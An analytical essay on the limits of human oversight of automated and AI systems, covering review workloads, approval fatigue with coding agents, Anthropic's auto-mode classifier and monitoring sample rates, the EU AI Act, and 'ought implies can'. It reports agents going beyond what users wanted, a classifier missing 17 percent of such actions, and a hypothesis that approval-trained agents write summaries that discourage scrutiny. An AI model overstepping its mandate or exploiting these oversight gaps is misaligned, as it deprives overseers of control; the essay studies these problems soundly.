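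Emergency braking is a good decision to automate because it is simple and mistakes usually do little harm. Unnecessary braking annoys people and occasionally causes a rear-end collision, which is one reason designers make the car brake only when a crash is close. Firing a missile at a friendly aircraft is much worse and irreversible.

### Defending networks without human approval

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argued that human approval could cause defenders to lose to faster attackers in cyber conflict. Its main evidence is the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. The tracker's projections put it below an hour by the end of 2026 and below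 a minute by 2028. AI tools can find a flaw and write the repair, but the repair then waits for a person's approval, a step an attacker may not have.

An hour is enough for someone on duty to examine one urgent repair, though examining hundreds at once would be much harder. The tracker also measures the time to the first attack anywhere, and most networks will not be the first target. If the average falls below a minute, a person will not be able to usefully approve each repair before the attacks begin, as the essay argues.

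Removing human approval also has dangers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand.

The trading rules suggest a compromise in which software immediately takes an action that people can reverse, and people decide what to do next. For example, software could immediately disconnect an infected computer from the network, and a person could decide an hour later whether to repair, erase or reconnect it. The Cipher Brief's essay leaves room for this, since it accepts slowing a system down or narrowing its scope so that people can review its decisions, and calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

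Pausing to gain time works less well against an attacker than in a market. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but a defender who pauses does not stop the attacker. Disconnecting a computer prevents an attack from spreading through it, but may also interrupt a service people depend on, such as access to hospital records. An attacker who knew about the safeguard could trigger it to cause that disruption. Defenders can therefore pause only systems they can do without for a while, and they need to identify these before an attack.

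## More decisions than a person can review

When a system can safely wait for each decision, minimum response time no longer matters, but review capacity still does, because all the other decisions are waiting too. A reviewer can keep up only if

number of decisions × minutes needed for each ≤ minutes available

Suppose an AI agent sends its supervisor 500 approval requests a day, and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 16.7 hours, and the supervisor can check only 240 in an eight-hour day. Answering all 500 in that time would leave less than a minute for each. Three people could share the work and still have time for breaks.

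A small shortfall also matters if it lasts. If 250 requests arrive each day, the same supervisor falls behind by ten a day and has 200 requests waiting after four working weeks.

Even a reviewer who meets the condition may keep people waiting, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes two minutes, a standard result from the mathematics of queues gives the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request as

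u/(1 − u) minutes

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. The wait is one minute when reviews fill half the day, nine minutes when they fill 90 percent, and 49 minutes when they fill 98 percent. Long before the day is full, everyone who depends on the agent has a reason to want the reviewer to hurry.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, apply the same condition to software companies. Agents working in parallel can produce changes at almost any rate, but people's capacity to verify them grows at most in proportion to the number of reviewers. They argue that when the changes far enough exceed this capacity, reviewers stop examining them and rely on a substitute, such as a report that the automated tests passed. The company's records look the same whether or not reviewers examined the changes. Someone still has the authority to approve each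 change, but nobody understands it well enough to be responsible for it. Romanchuk and Bondar expect extra automated tests to make this worse by giving reviewers more reasons not to look at the code.

They offer no data, and the sharp threshold they describe is the least convincing part of their argument. An overloaded reviewer might instead check every tenth change properly, or give each one slightly less attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) also argues that review becomes a formality when volume stays above capacity, and proposes limiting what comes in. But an AI system choosing what to let in may make the kind of mistake the review is meant to catch, and a person choosing would use up the time the limit was meant to save. A simple cap on numbers avoids both problems but may hold back important work along with the rest.

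### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. An algorithm compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

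One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Reviewing them at two minutes each would have taken about 4,000 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 330, so she could not have reviewed them all properly. But lack of time does not explain a speed of 1.2 seconds per claim. At that rate she would have finished in about 40 hours, while 330 hours would have allowed nearly ten seconds per claim.

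Cigna had designed the process to be cheap. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Alan Muney, who led the team that developed the system, said reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said the system sped up payment for routine screenings. When patients sued, it said it used the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures, according to The Hospitalist.

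The documents do not show how many of the denials were wrong, and a fast denial may be correct if the list is good. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for his vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, so a person with the record and enough time caught the mistake. But Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal, and reviewers who see only appeals cannot correct the other denials.

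### Approving what an agent asks for

Programmers get far fewer requests from their AI agents than Cigna's doctors got claims, but they too approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the share at 93 percent and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic put the share at 97 percent.

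A high approval rate is not enough to show carelessness. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents to them, which suggests that they read more carefully when a decision is larger and comes up less often. (They may also reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently.)

Many users avoid the approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

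Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

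Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may reflect differences between people, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue cannot be the main cause of the failures, since about five testers in six missed the command even early on. They may have become complacent before the study began, or cared little about a test environment that contained none of their own work. People guarding their own files would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead, but the gap was so large that better testers probably would not have closed it.

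### Checking without finding the fault

Other reviewers try and still fail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite containing a defect in the other two. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

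In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the hidden defect made it ignore refunds. A reviewer could find this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should bring the total to zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

The table follows the 71 tasks with a hidden defect for which the researchers had a result.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
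|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39 percent. Most failures to fix a defect came early, when people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for. In five tasks, people had the evidence but misread it.

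In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers may therefore tell a manager that they have enough time even when they are missing defects.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Both figures include time spent instructing the agent, and part of the difference must be the time it took to fix the code. Even so, a company that sets workloads by timing reviewers who miss defects may expect nearly twice as much as a careful reviewer can do. An eight-hour day has room for 82 tasks at 5.8 minutes each but only 44 at 10.8 minutes.

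More time would not be enough for every programmer to fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed about 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The share fixed also ranged from 8 percent in the hardest task to 75 percent in the easiest, so the overall rate is a poor predictor of the rate for other kinds of code.

Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been correct, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may account for some of the improvement. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only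 six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat that result as suggestive.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of AI agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool commands faster than a user can read them. Users also lose practice at the underlying job, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, and come to rely on the agent more.

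This position paper has no experiment of its own and takes its data from other studies, some of them closely relevant. In one, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is less relevant, such as a study that found weaker connections in brain activity among people who wrote essays with an AI system. Several of the reports of dulled attention are users' personal accounts.

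Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, this training could reward agents for producing confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, which would make later users check even less. This hypothesis is the most worrying part of the argument. It is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it happens in coding agents.

The programming experiment gives some reason to doubt that AI agents do lasting damage to skills. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between people's experience with agents and how many hidden defects they fixed, whereas Mitchell and colleagues would presumably expect heavy users to do worse. But the study had 36 participants, who described their own experience, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The decline in Anthropic's test happened within a single session, so it cannot show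 whether skills fade over months.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also suggest having the agent finish a unit of work and present the changes together, so that the reviewer makes one careful decision instead of twenty hurried ones. Companies could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

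### Choosing what to review

A company with too many decisions for people to review can send only some of them to a person, as AI developers already do. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). At ten minutes each, reviewing every flagged record would take more than 400 full-time staff. The systems flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people review about one in a million of all records.

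How much a small sample can reveal depends on how common the faults are. If a reviewer checks n of N actions at random and recognises a share h of the faults they look at, the chance of finding at least one of D faults is roughly

1 − (1 − h × n/N)^D

Suppose the supervisor with 500 requests a day lets the actions go ahead and spends two hours checking 60 of them afterwards. The second column of results uses the 39 percent figure from the programming experiment.

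| Faulty actions among the 500 | Chance of finding one if the reviewer recognises every fault | Chance if the reviewer recognises 39 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96% | 70% |
| 1 | 12% | 5% |

Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an agent often goes wrong, but it is unlikely to stop a single disaster. Reviewers also find the faults after the event, so sampling suits reversible actions.

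Ranking actions by risk lets reviewers spend their time on those that could do the most harm. Anthropic's system lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because these actions are harmless or easy to reverse. An automated classifier checks the rest. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly block two out of 500 harmless actions a day, which a person could easily review.

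But a person never sees the actions the classifier lets through. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of the 52 were actions that Anthropic employees had refused during their work, which is evidence in favour of human reviewers. Anthropic says that for someone who already checks every action carefully, switching to the classifier is arguably worse.

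It also matters whether the classifier blocks an action or only refers it to a person. In the test with 1,053 testers, the classifier and the tester both stopped the command in 137 cases. If the classifier had only referred commands to the testers, and they had made the same decisions, only those 137 commands would have been stopped, slightly fewer than the testers stopped without it. People would probably look harder at a request that came with a warning, especially if warnings were rare. Adding testers after a classifier that blocks on its own would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

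*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the company has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The report also recommends tools that search, group and summarise the records of what agents did. These tools can reduce the time needed to review each decision, as long as the summary includes whatever went wrong.

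Reid and colleagues also suggest a way for a company to find out how many minutes a proper review takes. The company gives reviewers a set of past decisions and plenty of time, then compares the number of faults they find with the number they catch under the normal workload. If they catch far fewer under the normal workload, that workload is too high, even if the reviewers say otherwise. Reid and colleagues offer this and their other suggestions as guidance and have not tested them together.

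### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, its published text of the provision, developers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

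- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation
- intervene, or stop it safely.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Annex III does not list software development, so these rules do not cover most coding agents.

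Article 14 does not specify how many decisions an overseer may have to handle or how much time each should get. Suppose a company's hiring system rejects 500 applicants a day, and one trained employee oversees it. She understands the system, knows the danger of relying on it, and can reverse any rejection with one click. For any one applicant, she has every ability listed in Article 14. But if a proper check takes two minutes, she can check at most 240 applicants in an eight-hour day.

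A court might decide that oversight at under a minute per applicant is not effective. It might also accept a random sample or a ranking by risk, because under Article 14 a person does not generally have to approve each decision, and oversight should match the risks. The company could not know beforehand how many applicants per overseer would be too many.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This doubles the work, so 500 matches a day at two minutes per check would take 33.3 hours. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, border control, migration and asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

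The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include enough time and colleagues, which makes this requirement the most promising basis for a complaint about overload. But the article also leaves companies free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures.

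European data protection law limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, points out that regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around this. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data, so a signature after 1.2 seconds would be hard to defend.

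The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. It could use them to ask developers how many minutes a proper review takes and companies how many decisions each overseer receives in a day. An inspector could then multiply the two numbers and compare the result with the length of the overseer's shift.

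## What "can" means in "ought implies can"

An inspector who multiplied those two numbers and got 17 hours could fairly say that no overseer can do the job in a day. The company could reply that its overseer can check any single application on her list. Both may be right, because they mean different things by "can". Anyone who uses "ought implies can" to argue against an oversight duty has to say which meaning applies.

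### A careful version of the principle

Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit all accepted that "ought" implies "can", according to Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), who reject the principle in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*. Vranas (2007) gives one of the most thorough defences of it in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*. In his version, a person has an obligation at a given time only if they have both the ability and the opportunity to fulfil it at that time. Ability consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity is a situation that lets the person use them. A chess player may have the ability to beat someone who refuses to play, but not the opportunity.

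His argument has three premises:

- If a person has an obligation to do something, they have a reason to do it.
- If they have a reason to do it, it is a potential action of theirs.
- If it is a potential action of theirs, they have the ability and opportunity to do it.

The last premise is true by definition, because Vranas uses "potential action" to mean just that. He expects the middle premise to meet the most resistance. Someone might say, for example, that people have a reason to do whatever would be good for them, even if it is impossible. Vranas replies that a person under nuclear attack would then have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it. This is a good reply to that theory, but a critic could agree about the missile and still think that people have a reason to do some other impossible things.

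The obligations Vranas has in mind depend on the facts, whatever the person believes. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were able to hold their fire, so on his account they could have had an obligation not to shoot at the British Tornado. They lacked good evidence of what the aircraft was, which may excuse them, but that is a different excuse from being unable to hold their fire.

### People who make themselves unable

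The best-known objection concerns people who cause their own inability. A student goes to the cinema instead of writing a paper that is due at nine the next morning. At 8:57 she can't hand in a paper by nine, but it seems absurd to say that she has escaped the obligation by neglecting it.

Vranas answers that the obligation ended when she became unable to fulfil it, but that this does not excuse her. To support the first claim, he imagines that you have promised to return a friend's copy of a rare book by nine, but have left it in a distant country. At 8:30 you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which would suit your friend just as well. You ought to buy it and hand it over. If the original obligation still existed, you would owe your friend both copies by nine, and you evidently don't.

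Vranas considers a man who boards a plane to Seattle half an hour before his wedding in Boston. The man is to blame for boarding, because at that moment he could still have kept his promise. This is true even if the bride happens to cancel the wedding just after take-off. If she does not cancel, he can also be to blame for her humiliation, because people can be blameworthy for the bad consequences of what they do.

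The crash in Tempe fits this pattern. When the operator looked up, about a second before impact, she could probably no longer save Elaine Herzberg. On Vranas's account she had no obligation at that moment to prevent the collision, but she had already broken an obligation to watch the road, which she could have kept. Assigning blame this way requires an earlier moment when the person could have acted differently, which is easy to find if they put a phone in the console before setting off but may be impossible to find if their mind drifted without their noticing.

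Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who thinks such obligations survive, offers another explanation of why the principle seems true. He argues that "ought" conversationally implicates "can" rather than entailing it, meaning that listeners infer "can" from the speaker's purpose. People usually say "you ought to" as advice, and advice to do the impossible is useless. Listeners don't make this inference when the speaker's purpose is to blame someone.

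Streumer (2003), in *Does 'Ought' Conversationally Implicate 'Can'?*, argues that Sinnott-Armstrong is really committed to a hybrid of the two views. *'Ought Implies Can': Not So Pragmatic After All* goes further and argues that "can" fails the usual tests for conversational implicature. One test is whether a speaker can cancel the suggestion. "Some of the guests came, and in fact all of them did" is fine, but "you ought to be here by nine, and in fact you can't be" sounds odd. Some opponents of the principle, though, find "I ought, but I can't" coherent.

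The disagreement matters less to people who write oversight rules than it might seem. A rule tells supervisors in advance what to do, and Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that there is no point in telling people in advance that they ought to do the impossible. His claim that an "ought" can survive inability matters mainly afterwards, when someone is deciding whom to blame.

### What people say in surveys

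Buckwalter and Turri (2015) tested the principle on the public in eight experiments, reported in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*. Participants repeatedly attributed moral obligations to people who could not fulfil them, whatever the type or duration of the inability, but their judgements of blame depended heavily on whether the person was able to act.

The results of such studies seem to depend on their wording. In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, most participants said a man ought to keep a promise he was unable to keep, but only when the inability was his own fault. In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) argue that design problems in Buckwalter and Turri's experiments undermine their conclusion.

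Participants who say "he ought to" may just be expressing blame. Vranas had already made this point about the bride in Boston, who might naturally shout over the phone, "But you ought to be here by nine!" If the man then asked what he should do, she would tell him to come back as soon as he could, not by nine.

The surveys cannot settle whether the principle is true, because a majority can misunderstand a concept. But they suggest that the public, or a jury, may still hold a supervisor to a duty even if an expert testifies that nobody could have performed it. The problem may be worse for failures of attention. According to the University of Waterloo's *People attribute moral obligation and blame, regardless of ability*, people are more willing to doubt a psychological inability than a physical one.

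### Having an ability and being able to use it

The philosopher Alfred Mele wrote that he was able to golf, although he had not played for years, but was not able to golf just then because his office was too small. In philosophers' terms, he had the general ability to golf but lacked the specific ability. A person keeps a general ability in a wide range of circumstances, including many in which they can't use it. A specific ability is what they can do here and now, and corresponds roughly to Vranas's ability plus opportunity.

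Licences and training certificates are evidence of general ability. A trader who has passed every test still can't stop a faulty algorithm if the screen has frozen. Most oversight duties concern particular moments, so a supervisor needs the specific ability to act at those moments. Whether they have it depends largely on equipment, information and staffing that other people control.

The distinction does not settle the argument between the inspector and the company, because the overseer has the specific ability to check any application she chooses but can't check all 500 in a day at two minutes each. Under what philosophers call the agglomeration principle, someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. So if the overseer ought to check each of the 500, she ought to check them all. She cannot, so if "ought implies can" is true, she does not have all 500 duties.

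This result is useful, but it doesn't identify which duties she lacks. Some philosophers also reject agglomeration, because it turns a moral dilemma, in which a person ought to do each of two incompatible things, into a single, contradictory duty to do both. The company could reject it too, but would then be admitting that it put its overseer in a dilemma every working day.

### One success and many

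In 1976 Anthony Kenny discussed a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once by luck. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, points out that whether the player had the ability to hit it seems to depend on when we ask. After the throw, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. Before the throw, "I can hit it" is a much stronger claim, because it says that hitting the bull's-eye is within the player's control, which a fluke does not show.

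People can make the same mistake after an accident by inferring that a driver could have saved the car because others were able to. If one driver in twenty saved the car from a particular failure, it doesn't follow that the other nineteen could have, because the successful driver may have happened to look up at the right moment.

*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) examines similar cases to find out what "can" means. Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board, says, "I can hit the bullseye on this throw." Her claim isn't clearly true, even though it is possible that she will hit it, so "can" must mean more than that success is possible. The paper also considers an older proposal, that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. This explains why we hesitate over Susie, since it isn't clear she would hit the bullseye if she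 tried.

The older proposal has problems too, so Mandelkern and colleagues revise it. On their account, a person can do something if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. Whether an action is available depends partly on whether the person knows that it is a way of getting the result. An ability claim is then a kind of conditional guarantee. If one of forty unlabelled buttons stops a machine, an operator can, in a sense, press the right one, but can't guarantee to stop the machine.

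In *Agents’ Abilities*, Jaster argues that someone has an ability if they succeed in enough of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to, and that people can have an ability to different degrees. This account comes closest to what experimenters measure. A hit rate of 90 percent is an observer's success rate in a sample of situations in which they were trying to find the signal. To apply the account, we must also decide which situations are relevant, and results from alert volunteers in a 12-minute test may be a poor guide to performance in the eighth hour of a night shift.

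Vranas disagrees with all this, at least for the sense of "can" he uses. He says that a person may have an ability even if her skills don't make success likely, such as the ability to beat a chess opponent who usually wins. If she wins one game in ten, then on his account she can win today and could have an obligation to do so.

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, read "can" as "feasible", which requires that a person who tries has a reasonable chance of success. On their reading, someone who wins one game in ten probably has no obligation to win.

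The philosophers may not all mean the same thing by "can". Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, compare asking whether a dam can hold back a flood with asking whether an author can meet a deadline. People ask about the dam to predict what will happen, but they may think the author can meet the deadline and still predict that he won't.

An engineer who relies on a supervisor to prevent accidents is asking the same kind of question as the one about the dam. If the supervisor has a nine-in-ten chance of catching each automation failure, there is a one-in-ten chance of an accident each time. A court deciding whether the supervisor is to blame for missing one failure is asking a question closer to the one about the author. The supervisor may have been able, in Vranas's sense, to catch that failure, even if nobody could have caught every one.

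### "Can't" and "won't"

The political philosopher David Estlund defends demanding standards of justice against the objection that people are too selfish to meet them. He argues that a person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this standard, a man who leaves his rubbish by the road because he can't bring himself to dispose of it properly is still able to, and his unwillingness does not cancel his duty.

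Vranas uses a similar idea to answer an objection about addicts. If kleptomaniacs couldn't help stealing, they would steal in front of police officers, and most don't. Nicotine addicts manage not to smoke on aeroplanes. These impulses may be extremely hard to resist, but they are not irresistible. This suggests that we can distinguish "can't" from "won't" in practice by raising the stakes and seeing whether people's behaviour changes. Takeover times should be interpreted with the same care, because they reflect both inability and unwillingness to respond faster.

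Estlund's condition depends on a person not giving up, which makes it hard to apply to tasks in which people stop trying without deciding to. A driver's mind can wander, for example, without the driver refusing to watch. If a wandering mind counts as giving up, almost every lapse becomes a case of "won't". If it doesn't, a driver who intended to watch and didn't has tried and failed.

When someone can do something but predictably won't, that can still affect what other people should do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who has been asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than letting someone else do it. Should he accept?

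Jackson and Pargetter thought he should decline, because of what he would actually do if he accepted. Their opponents say he should accept, because he can accept and then write the review, and his laziness is a poor excuse for refusing. In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) accepted that perhaps nobody has ever done everything they ought to, but held that no ethical theory should make doing so impossible.

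An editor who knew how the professor would behave should find another reviewer, whichever side is right about him. A company that knows its staff approve requests without reading them is in the same position. The staff may have no excuse, since they could read the requests, but the company has no excuse either if it counts their approval as a safeguard.

### Attention is only partly under the will

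People can decide to look at a screen, but they can't decide to notice a fault on it or to stay attentive for the next hour. Urging did not help Mackworth's observers, but breaks, rewards and scores can improve attention, so it is less involuntary than a heartbeat.

Vranas discusses a similar problem about feelings. We naturally say that you ought to feel grateful to someone who saved your daughter's life, even if you hate that person and cannot immediately change how you feel. He suggests that you are obligated to act as a grateful person would and to do what you can to become grateful over time. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* (2018), Vranas extends the principle to obligations to feel, so someone who could not feel grateful would have no obligation to feel that way.

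A duty to stay attentive can be understood in the same way, as a duty to take certain actions: to sleep enough, put the phone away, take the breaks on offer and report when concentration fails. On this reading, a supervisor who does all of this and still misses a fault has kept the duty. But many rules also require the supervisor to catch the fault, and philosophers who write about lapses disagree on whether a person can be responsible for missing it.

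Murray and Vargas think people can be responsible for lapses they didn't choose. In their example, Randy promises to buy bourbon on the way to work, but he starts thinking about a paper he is writing and passes the shop without stopping. He never decided to break his promise, but they hold him responsible because he had the capacity to remember it at the right time and it was reasonable to expect him to use it. They call this capacity vigilance and attribute it to the brain's system for shifting attention when one task conflicts with another. Faye, by contrast, walks past a shop where she would have won a large prize as the millionth customer. She isn't at fault, because she had no way to know about the prize and could have won it only by luck.

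Murray and Vargas also say when a demand for vigilance is unreasonable. One case is when a person has good grounds for refusing the role, as a poor navigator does when friends expect to be guided through a foreign city. Another is when circumstances systematically defeat the person's competence. A supervisor could argue that long, uneventful watches do this. But Murray and Vargas do not discuss such work, and remembering an errand is a rather different task from watching for a rare signal.

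The main difficulty with their account is that Randy's general capacity to remember does not prove that he had the specific ability to remember as he passed the shop. Nothing reminded him, and he could not decide to think of something he had forgotten. He could have set a reminder earlier, which Murray and Vargas count as part of vigilance, but then the blame seems to belong to that earlier omission. Murray later argued in *The Place of the Trace* that control-based theories of responsibility do need to trace some kinds of negligence back in this way.

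Santiago Amaya studies slips, in which a person intends one thing and inadvertently does another. Amaya's *Out of Habit* gives the example of writing last year's date on a cheque in early January. *The Argument from Slips* stresses that slips happen to people who are both competent and willing. So neither "can't" nor "won't" describes slips well. A good observer's single missed signal may be like this. Even the prepared, undistracted people in the reaction-time study sometimes failed to respond in time.

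Amaya and John Doris argue that it often seems reasonable to hold people responsible for mistakes like these. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, objects that everyone forgets and overlooks things all the time, so such failures show no moral defect, and people can control them only indirectly, by taking precautions. An error made once in a thousand attempts can be called a slip, but if nearly every supervisor misses one signal in ten, the misses are better evidence of a limit on what people can do.

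George Sher goes furthest in extending responsibility to lapses. In one of his cases, Julian, a ferry pilot, starts thinking about his girlfriend and steers the boat onto rocks that were marked on the chart. On Sher's view, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Who Knew?* sets it out, Julian can be responsible without being aware that he is doing anything wrong if

- he had evidence that he was doing wrong
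- his failure to recognise it fell below a standard that applied to him
- the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make him who he is caused the failure.

Levy (2007), in *Restoring Control*, replies that this does not give Julian control. If his character explains why he was unaware of the rocks, it also explains why he could not steer round them. Levy thinks we control our actions only when consciousness plays some part in producing them, even if it did so earlier, such as when we trained ourselves in a habit. He imagines two equally well-meaning women working to overcome an unconscious bias. One of them acts on it only because, through no fault of her own, she is too distracted to correct it. Levy thinks it would be unfair to blame her for her bad luck.

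Sher's conditions are also harder to satisfy for supervisors than for Julian. If people doing the job normally lapse at a certain rate, a lapse may reflect how human attention works more than the person's character, and it may not fall below a fair standard. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that "responsible" can mean several things. Julian might deserve to lose his job as a pilot without deserving prison, and removing a supervisor who often lapses need not imply that they were to blame for the lapses.

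### A three-way test

The philosopher Robert Stern argues that "ought implies can" is too weak to determine how much morality can demand, because the principle does not imply that duties should be adjusted to what people find manageable. On Vranas's reading, it excludes only what a person lacks the ability or opportunity to do. A rule that relies on a supervisor for safety needs a stricter test that also considers how often people succeed.

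| Class of duty | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible outright | The task needs more time or information than anyone in that position has | One genuine success |
| Not reliably achievable | Capable people who are trying succeed, but less often than the duty requires | A high enough success rate under working conditions |
| Merely hard | People succeed as often as the duty requires, at a cost they can bear | A success rate that falls too low as the work goes on |

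A duty is impossible if the least time anyone could need to perform it exceeds the time available, whether for one response or for a whole shift's reviews. Showing this does not require a survey of supervisors. A coincidental success does not show that the duty is possible. Someone who happens to press a stop button a hundredth of a second after a fault appears must have started moving before the fault did, and so was not responding to it.

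A duty is "not reliably achievable" only relative to a required success rate. A duty to catch every failure, read literally, requires 100 percent, and almost no human work would meet that standard. Whoever imposes the duty should therefore say how many misses the system can tolerate. Suppose it can tolerate one in a hundred. A supervisor who missed five of 50 failures would almost certainly not meet that standard, because a supervisor who met it would do so badly in only about one in 7,000 such tests. Showing that a supervisor does meet it takes a much longer test. For the usual 95 percent confidence, the supervisor would have to catch about 300 failures in a row.

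The trials also have to resemble the work, with failures as rare and shifts as long as the supervisor will face. Participants need a good reason to succeed, because otherwise a low score might only mean that they were bored. If a reward raises the score to the required rate, the earlier failures were closer to unwillingness than inability. If only breaks or feedback raise it that far, the supervisor can perform the duty only with that support, so part of the duty belongs to the employer who has to provide it.

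Averages can hide differences between people. A group that catches 90 percent of failures might consist of people who each catch nine in ten, or of nine people who catch everything and one who catches nothing. In the second case, the employer could meet the duty by choosing better supervisors.

A steady success rate with signs of strain is evidence that a duty is hard but possible. Baggage screeners showed this pattern when they worked through a simulated hour without a break. Such strain may be a good reason to change the rule or pay people more, but it does not make the duty impossible. A one-hour test also cannot show whether the screeners could keep this up for a year.

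## Which oversight duties are impossible and which are only hard

Strain does not release a screener from a duty, but inability might. Anyone who wants to use the measurements against an oversight duty needs an argument like this:

- A person has a duty to do something only if they can do it.
- A measured limit shows that this supervisor cannot do what the rule requires.
- So this supervisor has no such duty.

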